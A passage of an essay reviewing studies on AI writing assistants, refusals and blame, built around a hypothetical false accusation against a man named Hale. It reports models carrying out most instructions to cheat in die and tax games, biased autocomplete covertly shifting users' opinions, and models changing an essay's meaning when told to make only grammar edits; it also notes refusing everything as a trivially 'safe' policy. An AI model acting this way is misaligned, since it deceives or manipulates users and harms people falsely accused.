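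All seven authors worked at OpenAI. They didn't report separate results for users who supplied a draft, and they put defamatory statements, leaks of personal data and political manipulation in a single category that made up just under 10 percent of the prompts. The method might work well on accusations like the one against Hale, but these averages can't show whether it does.

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* points out that "a model can be safe if it refuses everything". *ALTSTEER* (2026) also proposes making refusals more useful, by steering them towards an explanation and a constructive alternative without changing which requests the model refuses. That would help the user who wants Hale investigated, but the model would still decide which requests to refuse.

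### Dishonest instructions to people and machines

The printers who refused to print Joyce feared the law, but people also refuse work they think is wrong. A user with an assistant no longer needs a typist or translator who might object. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference such an objector might make.

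The researchers used a game in which players report ten die rolls and earn 1 to 6 cents for each, depending on the number they report, so a player can cheat by reporting sixes they didn't roll. In the main experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for someone or something else to report the rolls, and another 975 people received instructions and were paid more if they followed them. The researchers gave the same kinds of instructions to GPT-4 and later to three other models. They repeated the experiment with a tax game, in which underreporting income reduced a donation to the Red Cross.

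Across the two games, people carried out about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95 percent in the die game and 60 percent in the tax game. The researchers suggest that the models may have complied less in the tax game because tax evasion is a familiar kind of wrongdoing.

Suppose one typist in three would type a false accusation. A determined user would eventually find one, but would have to ask three people on average. The two who refused would know the plan, and either might talk the user out of it or warn Hale. If an assistant complied 95 percent of the time, nearly every user would succeed at the first attempt and nobody else would know.

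This comparison probably exaggerates the loss. A typist may not think about what a letter says, while the people in the experiment had a short and obviously dishonest instruction in front of them. The game also had no honest users whom a refusal could hurt, whereas a typist who dislikes accusations might refuse to type a true one. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the stakes were a few cents, so the rates don't predict how a current assistant would respond to blackmail.

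In the die game, people asked machines to cheat no more than they asked other people to, and in the tax game the difference was small. How they gave the instruction mattered much more. In earlier experiments with simple programs, 95 percent of players were honest when they reported their own rolls. About 75 percent were honest when they had to tell the program which number to report for each roll. Only about 15 percent were honest when they could set a dial between accuracy and profit, which let them benefit from a lie without stating one.

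Asking an assistant to "make it stronger" works like setting the dial. A user who would never type "say he stole £90 in March" may accept that sentence after asking only for a more convincing complaint. Köbis and colleagues mention a case in which authorities sanctioned the maker of a review-writing tool that turned vague guidance into specific but false claims. Such a provider can't fairly put all the blame on the user, because its tool wrote the false claims and made it easier for the user to avoid asking for them.

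Providers can restore some of the resistance. The researchers tried adding a general reminder about honesty, a reminder about dice, and an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls. The ban worked best when they attached it to the end of the user's message. With every other combination of wording and placement, three of the four models still usually cheated in the die game. This suggests that the instruction "add no facts about a named person that the user hasn't supplied" would help Hale more than a general instruction to be honest, though nobody in these experiments tested it on a draft.

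### What suggestions do to the writer

Experiments on writing with AI show that people endorse what an assistant adds, but that their endorsement is a poor check on those additions. This weakens the argument a provider might make that users read the finished text and make it their own.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from a version of GPT-3 that favoured one side. Waldron reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it. Their answers to a later survey also moved towards the assistant's side, although the effect of the assistant critical of social media was small,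 at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which covers two experiments with 2,582 participants. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that suggestions in favour of standardised testing moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 percent of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. A plain list of the same arguments had less effect, so new information can't fully explain the shift.

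The second experiment covered the death penalty, fracking and two other subjects. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how each person's views changed. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, and warning people about the bias beforehand didn't reduce the shift. Most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them. The results support the original finding, but the two teams shared members, and neither experiment showed whether the new opinions lasted.

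In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and by analysing records of 1,291 sessions from Jakesch's experiment. Writers often stopped working out their own next point and started deciding whether they agreed with the suggested one. One said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the suggestions. Another described the edited result as "the same ideas, but just written differently". The writers still felt in control because they could reject or change anything.

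Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of mentioning it in their essay. When the researchers counted only words that people had typed themselves, the odds were still 65 percent higher. The writers' own choice of topics could explain some of this link, since the assistant based its suggestions on what they had already typed. But the researchers also assigned people at random to a critical or a favourable assistant. Those with the critical one wrote more about addiction and bullying, and those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. Because the assignment was random, the suggestions must have caused at least part of this difference.

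A log of who typed each sentence would therefore miss some of an assistant's influence. If an assistant suggests that Hale may have stolen before, and the user deletes the suggestion but then types "It was not the first time", the log would attribute the claim entirely to the user.

### When an assistant only rewrites

Those experiments mostly involved assistants that suggested new points. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) also tested assistants that reworked a writer's own paragraph. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political issues. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced another version, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped write.

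Writers edited only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, usually lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own 63 percent of the time. The AI paragraphs made writers seem to readers more confident, more extreme and better educated, but less angry. On average, readers' ratings moved by 10.5 points out of 100 when the model had only a number showing how far the writer agreed. When the model had the writer's full paragraph, ratings moved by 6.0 points if it improved the paragraph and 4.8 if it only rewrote it.

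*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when told to make only grammar edits. It also reports that people who relied heavily on a model wrote nearly 70 percent more essays that took no side, whereas Röttger's readers saw more extreme opinions. The tasks differed, so both results could be right, but neither supports the idea that a model leaves a writer's position unchanged.

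An assistant asked to correct "theif" in the Hale draft could also polish the rest of the text. If the findings on political paragraphs apply here, the polished version would sound more certain and less angry, and the manager might believe it more readily although it contained no new evidence. Röttger and colleagues found that readers trusted writers more, and were more easily persuaded, when the AI had distorted the writing more. A provider that wants to claim it only transformed the user's text should make sure its model can correct spelling without changing anything else.

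Most writers disliked the idea of AI making their views seem more extreme, but warnings about it didn't lead them to edit more or to choose their own version more often. Many may have thought clearer writing mattered more. In about half the cases where writers preferred the AI paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

A user who sends the message about Hale has adopted it, but a provider that knows how rarely people edit should expect an invented theft to reach the forty colleagues. The mock jurors who divided fault between users and companies had no evidence of how rarely people edit, which might have led them to assign more fault to the company.

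### Testing accusations directly

None of the studies cited here used an accusation against a private individual. A direct test could take several hundred such complaints, some true and some false, and ask models to correct, translate, continue and add evidence to each one, and also to write the same complaints from scratch. Some of the drafts could be presented as fiction to measure how often models refuse novelists. Researchers could count refusals, partial refusals and invented facts separately.

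Such a test would not show whether users come to believe the details an assistant invents. The co-writing experiments measured opinions about public issues, not false memories of events such as a theft in March. Researchers would also have to follow users after a refusal to learn how many give up, write the text themselves or find another tool. The assumption that 90 percent of refused blackmailers would find help elsewhere was only an illustration, and the experiments here provide no better estimate.
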